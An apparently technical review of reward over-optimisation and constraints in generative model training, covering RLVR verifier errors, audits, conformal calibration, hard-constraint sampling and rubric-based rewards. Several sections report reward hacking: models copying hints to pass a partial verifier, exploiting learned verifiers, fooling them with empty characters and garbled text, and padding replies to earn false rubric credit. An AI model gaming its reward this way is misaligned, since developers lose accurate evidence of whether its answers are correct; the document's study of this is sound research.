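Suppose a developer has trained a generator π against a learned reward f and wants to know how well it does on the true value v, where f and v both lie between 0 and 1. The developer draws n prompts, samples K answers to each, and averages f(x) − β·ℓ(x), where β = 1/α and ℓ(x) = ln(π(x)/p(x)) is the log ratio whose average is the KL divergence from the base model p. Training code often clips the log ratios to between −τ and τ, because a few answers can have very large ones. The developer wants to know the average of v(x) − β·ℓ(x) over all prompts and answers, with the log ratios unclipped.

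Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the two figures differ by at most

(1 + 2βτ)·( √( ln(4/δ)/(2n) ) + √( ln(4/δ)/(2nK) ) ) + C·√L + β·E_π[ |ℓ − ℓ_τ| ],

where ℓ_τ is the clipped log ratio. Output E from the earlier examples, whose share steering raised from one in a million to 62%, shows how large each part can be. Dividing all the scores by 15 and setting α to 15 gives the same steered model, with f(E) = 1 and β = 1/15. Suppose that E is worthless, that every other score is correct, and that the same holds for every prompt.

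The part with the square roots is sampling error. For 1,000 prompts with four answers each, τ = 10 and δ = 0.05, it is 0.16. Spreading the same 4,000 answers over 4,000 prompts lowers it to 0.11, while using only 250 prompts raises it to 0.27. These figures assume the developer chose the generator before drawing the samples. Using the samples to pick the best of 20 saved versions increases the sampling error by 36%.

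The reward model f has an average error of at most C·√L on the steered model's outputs, where L is its average squared error on its training outputs. If those came from the base model p, C is √(1 + χ²(π‖p)), which grows as steering moves the generator π away from p. The proof rewrites the average error under π as the average under p of (π(x)/p(x))·(f(x) − v(x)). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most the root mean square of the ratio, which is C, times the root mean square of the error, which is √L. In the example, √L is only 0.001, but C is about 622, so the bound is 0.62. The score overrates the steered model by 0.62, so the bound is tight in this case.

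The last part is the error from clipping. Clipping lowers E's log ratio from 13.3 to 10, so the measured penalty is too small for the output that exploits the score. The average error is 0.14, and more samples don't reduce it. Raising τ to 13.3 removes this error and increases the sampling error only to 0.20. Tang and colleagues derive a rule for this trade-off that clips a smaller share of answers as the number of samples grows.

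The bound can be accurate and still not show that steering helped. In the four-output model with D worthless, the same inequality limits the overrating at α = 2 to 1.46. The average score is 1.62, so the true value must be at least 0.17, and it is actually 0.19. But the base model's true value was 0.20, which is above that guaranteed minimum. The theorem of Laidlaw and colleagues can show an improvement, but it needs an estimate of how well score and true value correlate.

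Developers also can't usually calculate L, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge, because pairwise comparisons don't reveal the true value of any single answer. The bound is more useful as a guide to which labels to collect. If coding questions make up 10% of the labelled prompts but half of the prompts in use, this difference can magnify the reward model's error by a factor of 1.67, even if the generator hasn't changed. New labels on coding questions would reduce that factor, and labels on the steered model's answers would reduce the part of C that comes from steering.

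### Covering only the best outputs

C is infinite if the generator produces anything the reward data could never contain. A pessimistic score needs less coverage. It subtracts a margin from each fitted score, with a larger margin for outputs that judges have compared less often. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2023 proof that a generator which maximises this score approaches the best option as comparisons accumulate, if the best option appears in at least some fixed share of the comparisons and all fitted scores lie within fixed limits. Bad outputs can be rare in the data, because the margin keeps their scores low.

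The limit on the scores matters in practice. When Zhu and colleagues simulated 60 comparisons among 10 or 20 options without limiting the scores, the pessimistic score was over-optimised too, and they suggest that the missing limit may be the reason. Without a limit, an option that has won its only comparison gets an infinite score, which stays infinite after a finite margin is subtracted. Neural reward models often lack such a limit too, and a valid margin for them is hard to calculate.

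### Calibration on held-out labels

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee for any predictor, however poor, by testing it on labelled examples that it didn't learn from. Suppose a chemist has a model that predicts the activity of compounds, and laboratory results for 99 compounds that the model wasn't trained on. The chemist sorts the model's errors on these 99 by size. If a new compound comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order, so it has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest of the 99. The range given by the prediction plus or minus that 90th error therefore contains the true activity at least 90% of the time. A poor predictor gives a wide range. The 90% is an average over compounds and data, so the range may miss the true activity much more often for one unusual class of compound.

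The same idea can set a cut-off score past which a system withholds an answer. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) calibrates such a cut-off without retraining the language model, and limits the risk from the worst answers instead of the average loss. Its theorem holds only for prompts drawn from the same distribution as the calibration prompts.

Steering breaks the assumption that the training data and the new compounds come from the same source, because it favours compounds that the predictor overrates. *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem for proteins. An engineer fits a model to measured proteins and uses it to choose new ones, so the new proteins depend on the data that trained the model.

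If the engineer can afford to keep some measured proteins out of the training set, reweighting solves the problem:

1. Fit the predictor to one part of the data and steer the generator with it.
2. Give each held-out protein, and the new one, the weight π(x)/p(x), where p is the distribution that produced the measured proteins.
3. Sort the held-out errors, placing the new protein's unknown error last, and find the error at which the running total of the weights reaches 90% of the whole.

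Measurements are expensive, so Fannjiang and colleagues also give a method that uses every measured protein for training. It tries each possible value for the new protein's measurement, refits the predictor with each protein left out in turn, and determines which proteins the generator would have favoured in each case. For some common predictors, such as ridge regression, this takes only n + 1 fits for n measured proteins. They prove that the resulting set of values contains the true one at least 90% of the time for any sample size, provided that the generator never proposes a protein that the original source couldn't have produced.

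The guarantee still holds under strong steering, but the range of values may become useless. If the weights of 99 held-out proteins average 1, and the new protein is more than 11 times as common under π as under p, its weight exceeds 10% of the total. The held-out proteins then make up less than 90% of the total, so the range includes every possible value. To avoid this, the number of held-out examples must be at least nine times π(x)/p(x). For a typical output of a language model steered 6 nats from its base, that means about 3,600 labeled examples.

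Fannjiang and colleagues sample their designs with probability proportional to exp(λ × predicted fitness), which is the tilted distribution with a uniform base model. They tested on fluorescent proteins that vary at 13 positions because a laboratory had measured the brightness of all 8,192 variants, which gave them the true value of every design. They recommend comparing the width of the ranges at several values of λ before choosing one. Unlike the KL divergence, this width is in the units of the property the engineer cares about.

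Another option is to calibrate on the steered system's own outputs, which removes the need for weights. *Calibrate What You SHIP* (2026) does this for image generation, where a verifier guides the search and a threshold then determines whether the finished picture is released. A threshold fitted on one set of pictures kept the risk within its budget in four tests on other sets of prompts. According to the paper, this should not be treated as a guarantee for new prompts, because both the risk and the share of pictures released varied between sets.

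The labels there came from a vision-language model, and replacing it with a different one changed the measured risks. A calibrated threshold controls the rate of whatever its labels record, so these guarantees apply to the labelling model's verdicts. Even a simple test gives a useful guarantee about the true property if the labels come from people who can recognise it. If they find no errors in 299 random outputs of the finished system, the system's error rate on similar prompts is below 1% with 95% confidence.

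### When accepted errors grow

Many developers of reasoning models have no such labels during training. They rely on a verifier that accepts or rejects each answer, for instance by running code on a set of tests. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses what happens in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) when a fixed verifier accepts some wrong answers. The paper assumes that the verifier never rejects a correct answer, so every answer is correct, an accepted error or rejected.

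Correct answers and wrong answers that are accepted both earn a reward of 1, so for each prompt the tilted distribution raises their probabilities by the same factor. Gradient training may change the ratio between them, because the probabilities of all the answers depend on the same parameters.

Let P_G, P_H and P_N be the probabilities of correct answers, accepted errors and rejected answers, and let h be the share of errors among the accepted answers. Write s_G, s_H and s_N for the gradients of ln P_G, ln P_H and ln P_N with respect to the generator's parameters. If training follows the exact gradient of the acceptance rate, h grows if and only if

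(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + h·‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0.

Moya and colleagues call the product of the two differences leakage. It is positive when the parameter changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct answers. The other term, which they call hack bias, arises because accepted errors contribute to the gradient in proportion to their share. Hack bias is never negative, and it grows with h if the gradients stay the same. Accepted errors can therefore reinforce their own growth, although negative leakage can outweigh this bias.

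The simplest case has one prompt, one answer of each kind, and a separate adjustable log-weight for each answer. The log of P_H/P_G changes at the rate (1 − P_G − P_H)·(P_H − P_G). The accepted answer that is already more common therefore becomes more common relative to the other, although the verifier rewards them equally.

A model can improve even as errors make up a growing share of its accepted answers. If acceptance rises from 60% to 80% while the share of errors rises from 30% to 40%, correct answers go from 42% to 48% of the total. If the share of errors rises to 50% instead, correct answers fall to 40%. Moya and colleagues simulated three cases, and the acceptance rate rose in all of them. Correctness improved throughout when errors initially made up 10% of accepted answers, rose and then fell when they made up 30%, and fell from the start when they made up 50%.

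### What the training record can't reveal

Moya and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee detecting, from the training logs alone, that a verifier is accepting wrong answers. They compare two training runs with the same starting model, verifier and random numbers. All accepted answers are correct in one run, but some are wrong in the other. The first prompt and answer are the same in both runs, so the fixed verifier returns the same verdict and the model receives the same update. Every later step is identical for the same reason. An alarm that depends only on the logs therefore goes off in both runs or in neither, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate, however long or detailed the logs are.

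Knowing that some accepted answers are wrong doesn't help identify which ones. If the labels in the second run are swapped, so that the correct answers become accepted errors and the accepted errors become correct, the verifier's verdicts and the record stay the same. Any prediction about whether a particular accepted answer is correct will be right under one labelling and wrong under the other, so its probability of being wrong is at least one half under at least one of them.

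The swap also rules out any guaranteed correction. Suppose a controller uses only the record to adjust the training updates, aiming to make accepted errors rarer without making correct answers rarer. It makes the same adjustments under both labellings, so any adjustment that lowers the probability of the errors under one labelling lowers the probability of the correct answers under the other.

The argument applies to any fixed accept-or-reject score, learned or hand-written, because it assumes only that the verdicts stay the same whatever the truth is. This holds for both a frozen neural classifier with a cut-off and a test program. The argument doesn't cover a constraint that keeps learning from new labels, since those labels may carry information about correctness.

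KL penalties are subject to the same limit, because they don't depend on which answers are correct. A related penalty, which restores the base model's ratio between two accepted answers, can bring errors back if training has already made the correct answer more common relative to the wrong one.

These are worst-case results: they allow for any labelling of the accepted answers to be the true one, even a labelling in which all the sound proofs are wrong. A reader who knows some mathematics can dismiss most of these labellings by reading the answers, and Moya and colleagues agree that such knowledge may make detection possible. The theorem still rules out trusting a rising reward curve, or any other statistic computed from the same verdicts, as evidence that the answers are correct.

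The assumption of no false negatives matters less here than in the results about growth. If the verifier also rejects some correct answers, even more labellings are possible, so the limits still hold. But total correctness can then fall while accepted errors become rarer, if the correct answers that the verifier rejects disappear fast enough. Learned classifiers are likely both to accept some errors and to reject some correct answers.

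### Audits

An audit checks whether an accepted answer is correct. Moya and colleagues use audits to estimate the gradient of P_H, the probability that an answer is accepted but wrong. The gradient shows how to change the parameters to make these errors less common. That change might also suppress correct answers, since they depend on the same parameters, so the method removes the part of the correction that would change the acceptance rate. The acceptance rate is the sum of P_H and P_G, the probability that an answer is accepted and correct, so any probability the correction takes from accepted errors must go to accepted correct answers.

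The correction also has to outweigh the verifier's own push towards errors. Let g be the gradient of the acceptance rate, h_⊥ the part of the gradient of P_H that is perpendicular to g, and λ the strength of the correction. If the audits cover all the errors that the model makes, accepted errors become rarer and correct answers more common whenever

λ·‖h_⊥‖² > ∇P_H·g.

If h_⊥ is zero, no correction of this kind immediately affects the errors. The result also applies only to a single moment in training. The share of errors stays low for longer only if the correction remains strong enough as the model changes.

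The theory assumes exact gradients, so Moya and colleagues also tested the method on a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, with ordinary sampled updates. The task was to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits from a lookup table. An answer was correct only if all 12 digits were right, but the verifier checked only the last two. Every prompt contained a hint with the last two digits right and the rest wrong, so copying the hint earned the full reward. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and answers that the verifier would reject. They then trained it with GRPO for 20 rounds of 16 answers each, without a KL penalty. The table below gives percentages of answers to test prompts, averaged over five runs for the trained models.

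| Training | Accepted | Correct | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5 | 30.5 | 39.1 |
| Verifier only | 99.4 | 2.2 | 97.2 |
| Correction, all accepted answers audited | 98.9 | 97.2 | 1.7 |
| Correction, a quarter audited | 99.5 | 95.2 | 4.4 |
| Correction without the projection, all audited | 99.7 | 98.4 | 1.2 |
| Correction without the projection, a quarter audited | 99.5 | 96.1 | 3.4 |

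Training on the verifier alone almost eliminated correct answers while the reward approached its maximum. If every prompt had started with the mixture in the first row, discarding the rejected answers would have left about 44% correct. Most of the damage therefore came from training favouring accepted wrong answers over accepted correct ones, not from the verifier's failure to reject errors that were already there.

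Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers took 72 labels per run on average, compared with 293 for auditing all of them. The projection, which removes the part of the correction that changes acceptance, made learning faster but didn't improve the final results. With full auditing, the model was correct on 85.0% of a separate set of prompts after five rounds with the projection, compared with 65.6% without it.

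The task was favourable to audits because it had one obvious shortcut, the model used it often from the start, and every audit was accurate. If an error makes up one in a thousand accepted answers, 72 random audits have only about a 7% chance of including an example of it. Real auditors also make mistakes, and may share some of them with the verifier. If a wrong answer always convinces both, the audited record is the same as it would be if the answer were correct, so the impossibility argument applies again.

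## Learned and hand-written constraints compared

Moya and colleagues tested a hand-written verifier that their model could exploit because it checked only two digits out of twelve. Other hand-written rules cover the whole property. For example, a single equation fully describes the requirement that the charges in a molecule sum to zero, and developers can enforce it exactly. Most properties that people care about fall between these cases, because someone can write down part of the property but the rest needs examples or judgement.

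### Exact enforcement

Some programs that sample from a language model can enforce a grammar, such as the rules for a valid data file, by excluding at each step every token that would make a valid output impossible. All outputs then obey the grammar, but their distribution may differ from that produced by sampling from the base model and discarding invalid outputs. Suppose the base model begins 90% of its outputs with X and 10% with Y, and that 1% of the outputs beginning with X obey the grammar, compared with all of those beginning with Y. If invalid outputs were discarded, about 8% of the remaining outputs would begin with X. The token-by-token program still begins 90% of its outputs with X, because a valid ending remains possible after X.

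Equations between continuous numbers need another method, because an ordinary generator practically never satisfies them by chance and filtering would leave nothing. Li, Sahu and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Generative Models with Hard Linear Equality Constraints*, consider constraints of the form Ax = k, where x is the output as a list of numbers and the matrix A and the vector k are fixed. Earlier methods draw an output and then move it to a nearby point that satisfies the equation. Li and colleagues change the distribution before drawing from it. If the model would draw x from a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, then x given Ax = k is also normal, with mean

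μ + ΣAᵀ(AΣAᵀ)⁻¹(k − Aμ).

For example, suppose two charges must sum to zero. The model predicts 2 for one, with a variance of 4, and 1 for the other, with a variance of 1, and the errors are independent. The sum is 3 too high. Moving to the nearest allowed point subtracts 1.5 from each charge and gives 0.5 and −0.5. The formula subtracts more from the less certain prediction and gives −0.4 and 0.4, a pair that is 1.7 times as probable under the model.

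To test this on diffusion models, Li and colleagues adjusted four collections of training photographs so that the brightness of every picture satisfied a linear equation. At least 99.9% of the pictures generated by ordinary models still broke the equation. When the constraint was built into the last denoising step, no pictures broke it. Image quality also improved slightly, with the FID falling from 4.17 to 3.81 on CIFAR-10 and by between 0.15 and 0.42 on the other collections. Li and colleagues don't report how much these figures vary between runs. The violation rate also makes the ordinary models look worse than they are, because it counts an error in brightness too small to notice the same as a large one.

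Exact enforcement can damage the output if the method ignores the model's distribution. Li and colleagues compared methods on handwritten digits using a variational autoencoder, a generator that learns to compress and reconstruct pictures. An earlier method that satisfied the equation every time raised the reconstruction loss from 15.0 to 37.1, while their own lowered it to 12.8. The difference was much smaller on a real chemical task, predicting the charges in porous crystals. Their method had an error of 0.0245, compared with 0.0251 for the best earlier way of keeping the crystal neutral, and this gap was smaller than the spread between runs.

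Constraints on a robot arm are harder, because its joints have to follow curved relations and stay within limits. A sampler can move each intermediate result back to the nearest allowed point, but the search for that point is slow and sometimes fails. Jeon, Muehlebach and Tao (2026), in *Efficient Diffusion Models under Nonconvex Equality and Inequality Constraints via Landing*, replace the search with a steady pull. If h is the amount by which an output violates an equation, the pull makes it shrink as

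h = h₀·exp(−cs),

where h₀ is the violation at the start, s grows with the noise variance accumulated so far, and c sets the strength of the pull. For limits such as a maximum angle, the pull carries the sample slightly inside the allowed region.

The formula is exact only for infinitely small steps, so a real sampler leaves small violations. In the robot test, the average violation of the equations was 0.000018, compared with 0.83 for an ordinary diffusion model. The arm's movements also resembled the real ones more closely. The Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero for identical distributions, fell from 0.50 to 0.28 in the smallest version of the task and from 0.75 to 0.39 in the largest. On a small molecule, Jeon and colleagues compared their sampler with a variant that searched for the nearest allowed point at every step. The variant spent 91% of its running time on the search, and 20%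 of its samples failed.

In another test, the constraint was a neural network fitted to the surface of a three-dimensional rabbit or cow. The samples lay almost exactly on the learned surface, with an average violation of about 0.00000015. Exact enforcement therefore requires only a function with usable gradients and a clear boundary between satisfied and violated, whether that function is learned or hand-written. But if the network has learned the shape incorrectly, for example by misplacing the rabbit's ear, the samples will reproduce the error. With a hand-written equation, a reader can at least compare the formula with what its author intended.

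### Constraints that cover part of the property

Driving rules are harder to write down than a shape such as a rabbit's. In *Improved Constrained Generation by Bridging Pretrained Generative Models*, Liang, Naderiparizi and colleagues (2026) steer a model that predicts where vehicles will go in the next three seconds. They wrote one loss for leaving the road and one for collisions. Each loss is zero exactly when the predicted path obeys its rule. They froze the trained model and added a small network that learns how to respond to the losses' gradients.

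On a merging lane, the share of predicted paths that left the road fell from 8.12% to 0.44%, and the collision rate fell from 0.39% to 0.27%. The average distance between the real path and the best of six predictions also fell, from 0.194 to 0.180. The predictions became slightly less varied. The method doesn't guarantee zero violations, and it can correct only what the two losses cover, so a car that stays on the road and hits nothing may still cut in dangerously or drive the wrong way.

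Using the gradients only during sampling, without any training, reduced off-road driving further, to 0.29%. In a simulation of bouncing balls, this method eliminated collisions, while the trained version left them in 0.01% of cases. But the untrained method lowered a bound on the likelihood of real data about five times as much as the trained version did, so the stricter enforcement reduced fidelity somewhat.

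A learned classifier can stand in for such a rule, but it introduces its own errors. Liang, Naderiparizi and colleagues cite a 2024 finding that when the proportion of forbidden outputs in a classifier's training data differed from the base model's violation rate, guidance pushed samples away from the boundary and into the interior of the allowed region. This is the same problem as training on the wrong proportion of toxic sentences. Drivers often keep close to the edge of a lane, so a model steered this way would avoid some good paths. The hand-written loss doesn't have this bias because it is zero everywhere inside the lane.

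### Checking answers in mathematics

Mathematics allows a more direct comparison, because developers can keep the generator, the problems and the training method fixed and change only the verifier. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, each problem comes with a known answer, and the verifier checks whether the model's answer matches it. A rule-based verifier is a program with hand-written rules for when two expressions are equal. A model-based verifier is a language model that compares the two answers and outputs whether they match.

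*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three popular rule-based verifiers on 8,000 answers to problems from four training datasets. GPT-4o labelled each answer as correct or incorrect, and its labels agreed closely with human ones on a sample of 1,000. The verifiers' precision was above 99%, meaning almost every answer they accepted was correct. But they accepted only 86% of the correct answers on average, a measure known as recall.

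Most of the rejected answers were correct but written in an unexpected form. A rule may fail to match 0.5π with 90°, or three hours with 180 minutes. Recall fell to 78% on the hardest of the four datasets, and below 60% on general science questions. It also fell as the generators became stronger, because stronger models solve problems whose answers take more complicated forms. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), which describes the training of another reasoning model, reports the same weakness in Math-Verify, a widely used checker. Math-Verify can misjudge unusual formatting, problems with several answers, and expressions it doesn't support.

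The rules reject some correct answers because of their form, which can change what the generator learns, whereas rejecting a random 14% would mostly just slow training. If a problem's answer can take several forms, the generator can learn to use a form the rules accept, which is fairly harmless. If the rules can't parse any form of the answer, the generator gets no reward for solving the problem and learns nothing from it.

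The gap is wider for complicated answers. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) study problems whose answers are matrices, sets, inequalities or piecewise functions. They collected 168 cases in which Math-Verify and o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, disagreed about whether an answer was right, and had people judge which was correct. o3 was correct in 94% of them. This is strong evidence for trusting o3 when the two disagree, but it doesn't measure how often they disagree or how often both are wrong.

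Reliance on rules also affects which problems developers choose. Most training sets and tests use problems whose answers are numbers or multiple-choice options, because a program can check them easily. A hand-written check can grade every answer correctly and still measure an easier skill than the one developers want. When Aggarwal and colleagues removed the options from multiple-choice problems, o3's score fell from 69.1% to 62.9%, and that of Qwen3-235B, a large open model, fell from 69.3% to 55.6%. Part of the drop occurred because the models could no longer score by guessing blindly. But they had also been working backwards from the options, so the multiple-choice version overstated their ability to derive an answer.

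### More accurate verifiers that fail in training

Huang and colleagues tested learned verifiers on answers that a rule-based verifier hadn't accepted. A 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model without special training recovered 49% of the correct answers among them, but about a third of the answers it accepted were wrong. The best verifier, a model trained for this task, recovered 86%, and 10% of the answers it accepted were wrong.

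They then built a hybrid that applies the rules first and uses the model to check only the answers the rules reject. With the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model, the hybrid's recall was about three percentage points higher than the rules' alone, and its precision stayed above 98%. They used this hybrid and two others to train a 7-billion-parameter generator. The table gives the generator's average score on six mathematics tests, using the best saved version from each run.

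| Verifier during training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 41.0 |
| Rules alone | 55.0 |
| Rules, then an untrained model | 57.3 |
| Rules, then the same model trained to verify | 55.6 |

Huang and colleagues trained the last verifier on labelled answers, and it was more accurate on the fixed test set than its untrained version. But during reinforcement learning, the generator found patterns that the verifier wrongly accepted. The reward kept rising while GPT-4o's assessment of the same answers did not. Judging this run by its best saved version makes it look better than it was, because that ignores what happened after the generator began exploiting the verifier.

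The verifier's accuracy on the test set didn't predict how it would behave in training, because the test set contained ordinary attempts at the problems, whereas training pushed the generator towards any answer that earned a reward. Similarly, held-out accuracy didn't predict over-optimisation in Rafailov and colleagues' summarisation experiments. The hybrid is also only as hard to exploit as its weaker part, because it accepts any answer that either the rules or the model accepts.

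Huang and colleagues later tried to fool the verifiers with empty characters and garbled text. Every verifier that wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict was easy to fool, with or without special training. The untrained model's good result may therefore mean only that the generator never found its weak points. Verifiers that output a verdict directly were much more robust, and a generator trained with one of them showed no sign of exploiting it. This training result is encouraging, but it comes from a single experiment.

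DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had already cited exploitation as a reason to prefer rules. Its 2025 report on the reasoning model R1 says the company trained the forerunner, R1-Zero, without neural reward models because they may be exploited in large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining them takes extra resources and complicates the process. The results of Huang and colleagues support the concern about exploitation, but their generator scored 2.3 points lower with rules alone than with the best hybrid, and 3.6 points lower on science questions.

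Rules can be far safer than learned judges when they cover the answer. Without a penalty, Ackermann and colleagues' larger generator got much better at school arithmetic when a fixed rule judged it and much worse when a language model did. The learned critic in *Escaping the Verifier*, which kept training, did almost as well on the number puzzle as a checking program. The danger seems to come mainly from judges that never change, and only a complete rule can safely stay fixed.

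A generator can exploit a hand-written rule that is incomplete. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) covers only rewards computed by a program, such as unit tests and exact matches, yet it describes a reward that rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. When a reward has several parts and the generator exploits the easy ones, Verma recommends making the whole reward depend on a correct answer, so that a model can't make up for a wrong answer with good formatting or a tidy sequence of tool calls.

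### Rubrics read by a model

Medical advice has no single correct answer that a program could look up. Developers can instead write a rubric for each question, listing what a good reply should contain, and have a language model mark each item. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied what happens when a generator trains on such marks. If w_k is the weight of item k, and g_k is 1 when the reader considers the item satisfied and 0 otherwise, the reward in their experiments is

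f(x) = Σ w_k·g_k / Σ w_k.

One item in their medical rubrics gives credit for stating that plasma volume rises more than red-cell mass during pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. If a careless reader gives credit to a reply that says only that blood volume rises, the error is in the reading. The rubric itself is at fault if no item penalises false statements, because even a perfect reader will then give full marks to a reply that makes the full statement correctly and adds ten false ones.

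Mahmoud and colleagues designed their experiment to measure misreadings and omissions separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open chatbot, on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions. In each field, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the reader and another used the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. For evaluation only, a panel of three still stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) read the same replies with the same rubrics. On replies from the model before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10% of the medical items and 20% of the science items, judged by the panel's majority. GPT-OSS-120B wrongly credited about 5% in both fields.

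Every 25 training steps, they looked at the items for which the model had just started to earn credit and calculated the weighted share that all three panel members rejected.

| Field | Weak reader | Strong reader |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | stayed at 15–21% |
| Science | rose from 63% to 75% | stayed at 19–28% |

With the weak reader, most of the newly earned credit was eventually false. Larger generators, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same pattern in medicine, starting near 39% and rising by about 25 points.

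A rising share doesn't necessarily mean more exploitation, because the share also rises when real improvements run out and false credits continue. But HealthBench, an outside test made up of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, points to actual harm. The model trained with the weak reader improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277. The model trained with the strong reader ended at 0.316.

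The figures for the strong reader need more caution. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared the readers with medical experts, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts about as well as the panel did (80.2 and 80.5 on a scale where 100 is perfect), so some of the credits that the panel rejected may have been deserved. But the measure counts a credit as false only if all three panel members reject it, so it misses cases where one of them made the same mistake as the reader.

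### How readers misread

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 false credits by cause, using language models to describe and classify each one. In 36%, the item had several requirements and the reply met only some of them. In 35%, the reader gave credit for something the reply implied but never stated, or for a claim without the explanation the item required. In the remaining 29%, the reader accepted a related idea, or just the right topic, in place of the specific claim.

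The weak reader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, and more training produced more of them, but the proportion of each kind was nearly the same for both readers, in both fields and throughout training. This suggests remedies such as splitting an item with two requirements into two, though Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test them.

Asking three large models about every item is expensive, so they also looked for a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They had the generator write replies with the rubric in view, then measured how much less probable those replies became when the rubric was removed. This gap should shrink as the model learns to meet the criteria without being shown them. The gap tracked the panel's reward closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 within each run. With the weak reader, the gap stopped shrinking around the time real progress ended,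 while the training reward kept rising to the end of the run. This doesn't contradict Moya and colleagues' proof that verdicts alone can't reveal accepted errors, because the gap also depends on the generator's understanding of the rubric.

### What rubrics leave out

To find omissions, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the trained model's replies with those of the model before rubric training. They used the medical run with the strong reader, where misreadings were rarest. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when it judged with the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it judged without one. The table gives the panel's average ratings, out of 7, in the comparison without a rubric.

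| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics help explain this pattern. About 90% of their weight went to things a reply should contain, such as facts, disclaimers and a clear style, and less than 9% went to avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing the facts that belong in an answer is easier than listing all the ways it can be wrong. During training, the model's success on the items about what to include rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its success on the items about what to avoid slipped from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its replies grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and made more incorrect claims.

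Another result suggests why the replies became so long. On the medical questions, the panel gave the original model a reward of 0.75 when the model's instructions included the rubric and 0.25 when they didn't. Training with the weak reader never raised the reward without the rubric above 0.38. The model could apparently satisfy most of the criteria when they were provided, so without them, mentioning as many facts as possible was a sensible way to include those the rubric might require.

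The judges without a rubric were still told to pay special attention to factual errors, and to rate a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate reply. Most readers of medical advice would probably agree, but the instruction describes almost exactly how the trained model fails, and may have widened the gap. The size of the loss also evidently depends on the questions. On the HealthBench questions, the overall rating fell by only 0.24, and the judges preferred the original model in 57% of the comparisons with a clear majority.

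Training with the strong reader instead of the weak one reduced the loss in quality but did not eliminate it. As judged by GPT-5.4 without a rubric, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points with the weak reader and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. Fixing the rest would mean changing the rubric, for example by adding penalties for false claims, which Mahmoud and colleagues leave to later work. They ran each configuration only once, and their explanation for the drop in quality is based on correlations.

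### Strengths and weaknesses side by side

The table compares the main options. A rubric appears separately because people write the criteria while a trained model applies them.

| | Hand-written rule | Learned constraint | Rubric read by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Only what people can specify in full | Anything with enough suitable examples | Whatever the authors list |
| Precision | Above 99% on mathematics answers | 66–90% on answers that the rules had rejected | False credit for 5% of items with a strong reader, 10–20% with a weak one |
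| Exactness | Can hold for every output | Can hold for the learned function, but not for the true property | None |
| Ease of gaming | Low if the rule is complete, high if it checks only a part | Often high if the function is frozen, lower if it keeps learning | High with a weak reader, and omissions remain with a strong one |
| Data needed | None, or a correct answer for each problem | Labels, comparisons or demonstrations | None for the rubric, but a well-trained reader |
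| Ease of inspection | Anyone who knows the language can read the rule | People have to run it and probe it | People can read the criteria but not how the model applies them |

The precision figures come from different tasks, so we can't use them to rank the three options. A controlled comparison would train the same generator for the same property, once with a hand-written rule and once with a learned function. Several experiments in mathematics have done this. In image generation, Mao and colleagues found that people preferred a generator trained with an adapting classifier to one trained with a fixed similarity formula, although both rewards relied on learned features.

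For physical systems and long answers, a comparison of learned and hand-written constraints still seems to be missing. Li and colleagues and Jeon and colleagues compare ways of enforcing a given constraint, but neither group trains a learned substitute for a hand-written one. The traffic study lists an earlier method with a learned critic, which had a collision rate of 1.03%, but apparently with a different base model. Mahmoud and colleagues vary the reader but keep the same rubric. Both constraints in Hu and colleagues' body-part experiment were learned. Molecule design has the same gap, because chemists use both formulas and trained predictors as constraints but usually measure different properties with them.

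### Designs that combine the two

In many systems, people choose the form of the constraint and a model learns the rest from data. In the hybrid verifier, rules settle the easy cases with little compute and almost no errors, and a model handles the answers that the rules can't parse. In the traffic model, people wrote the losses and a network learned how to respond to them. Hu and colleagues specified that body parts should match and had a network learn where the parts are. In each case, the learned component has a narrower job than judging the whole output, which makes its mistakes easier to find.

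Mu and colleagues at OpenAI designed Rule Based Rewards (2024), an early system of this kind for chatbot safety. People wrote simple propositions about a reply, such as that it contains an apology or that it judges the user. A language model estimated whether each proposition was true, and the system combined these estimates into a weighted score, with weights fitted to a small set of example replies ranked by how well they followed the safety policy. It then added this score to that of an ordinary reward model for helpfulness. When the policy changes, developers can edit the propositions and refit a few weights instead of collecting thousands of new comparisons. The design resembles a later rubric, but the same propositions serve for many prompts and include things a reply should not do.

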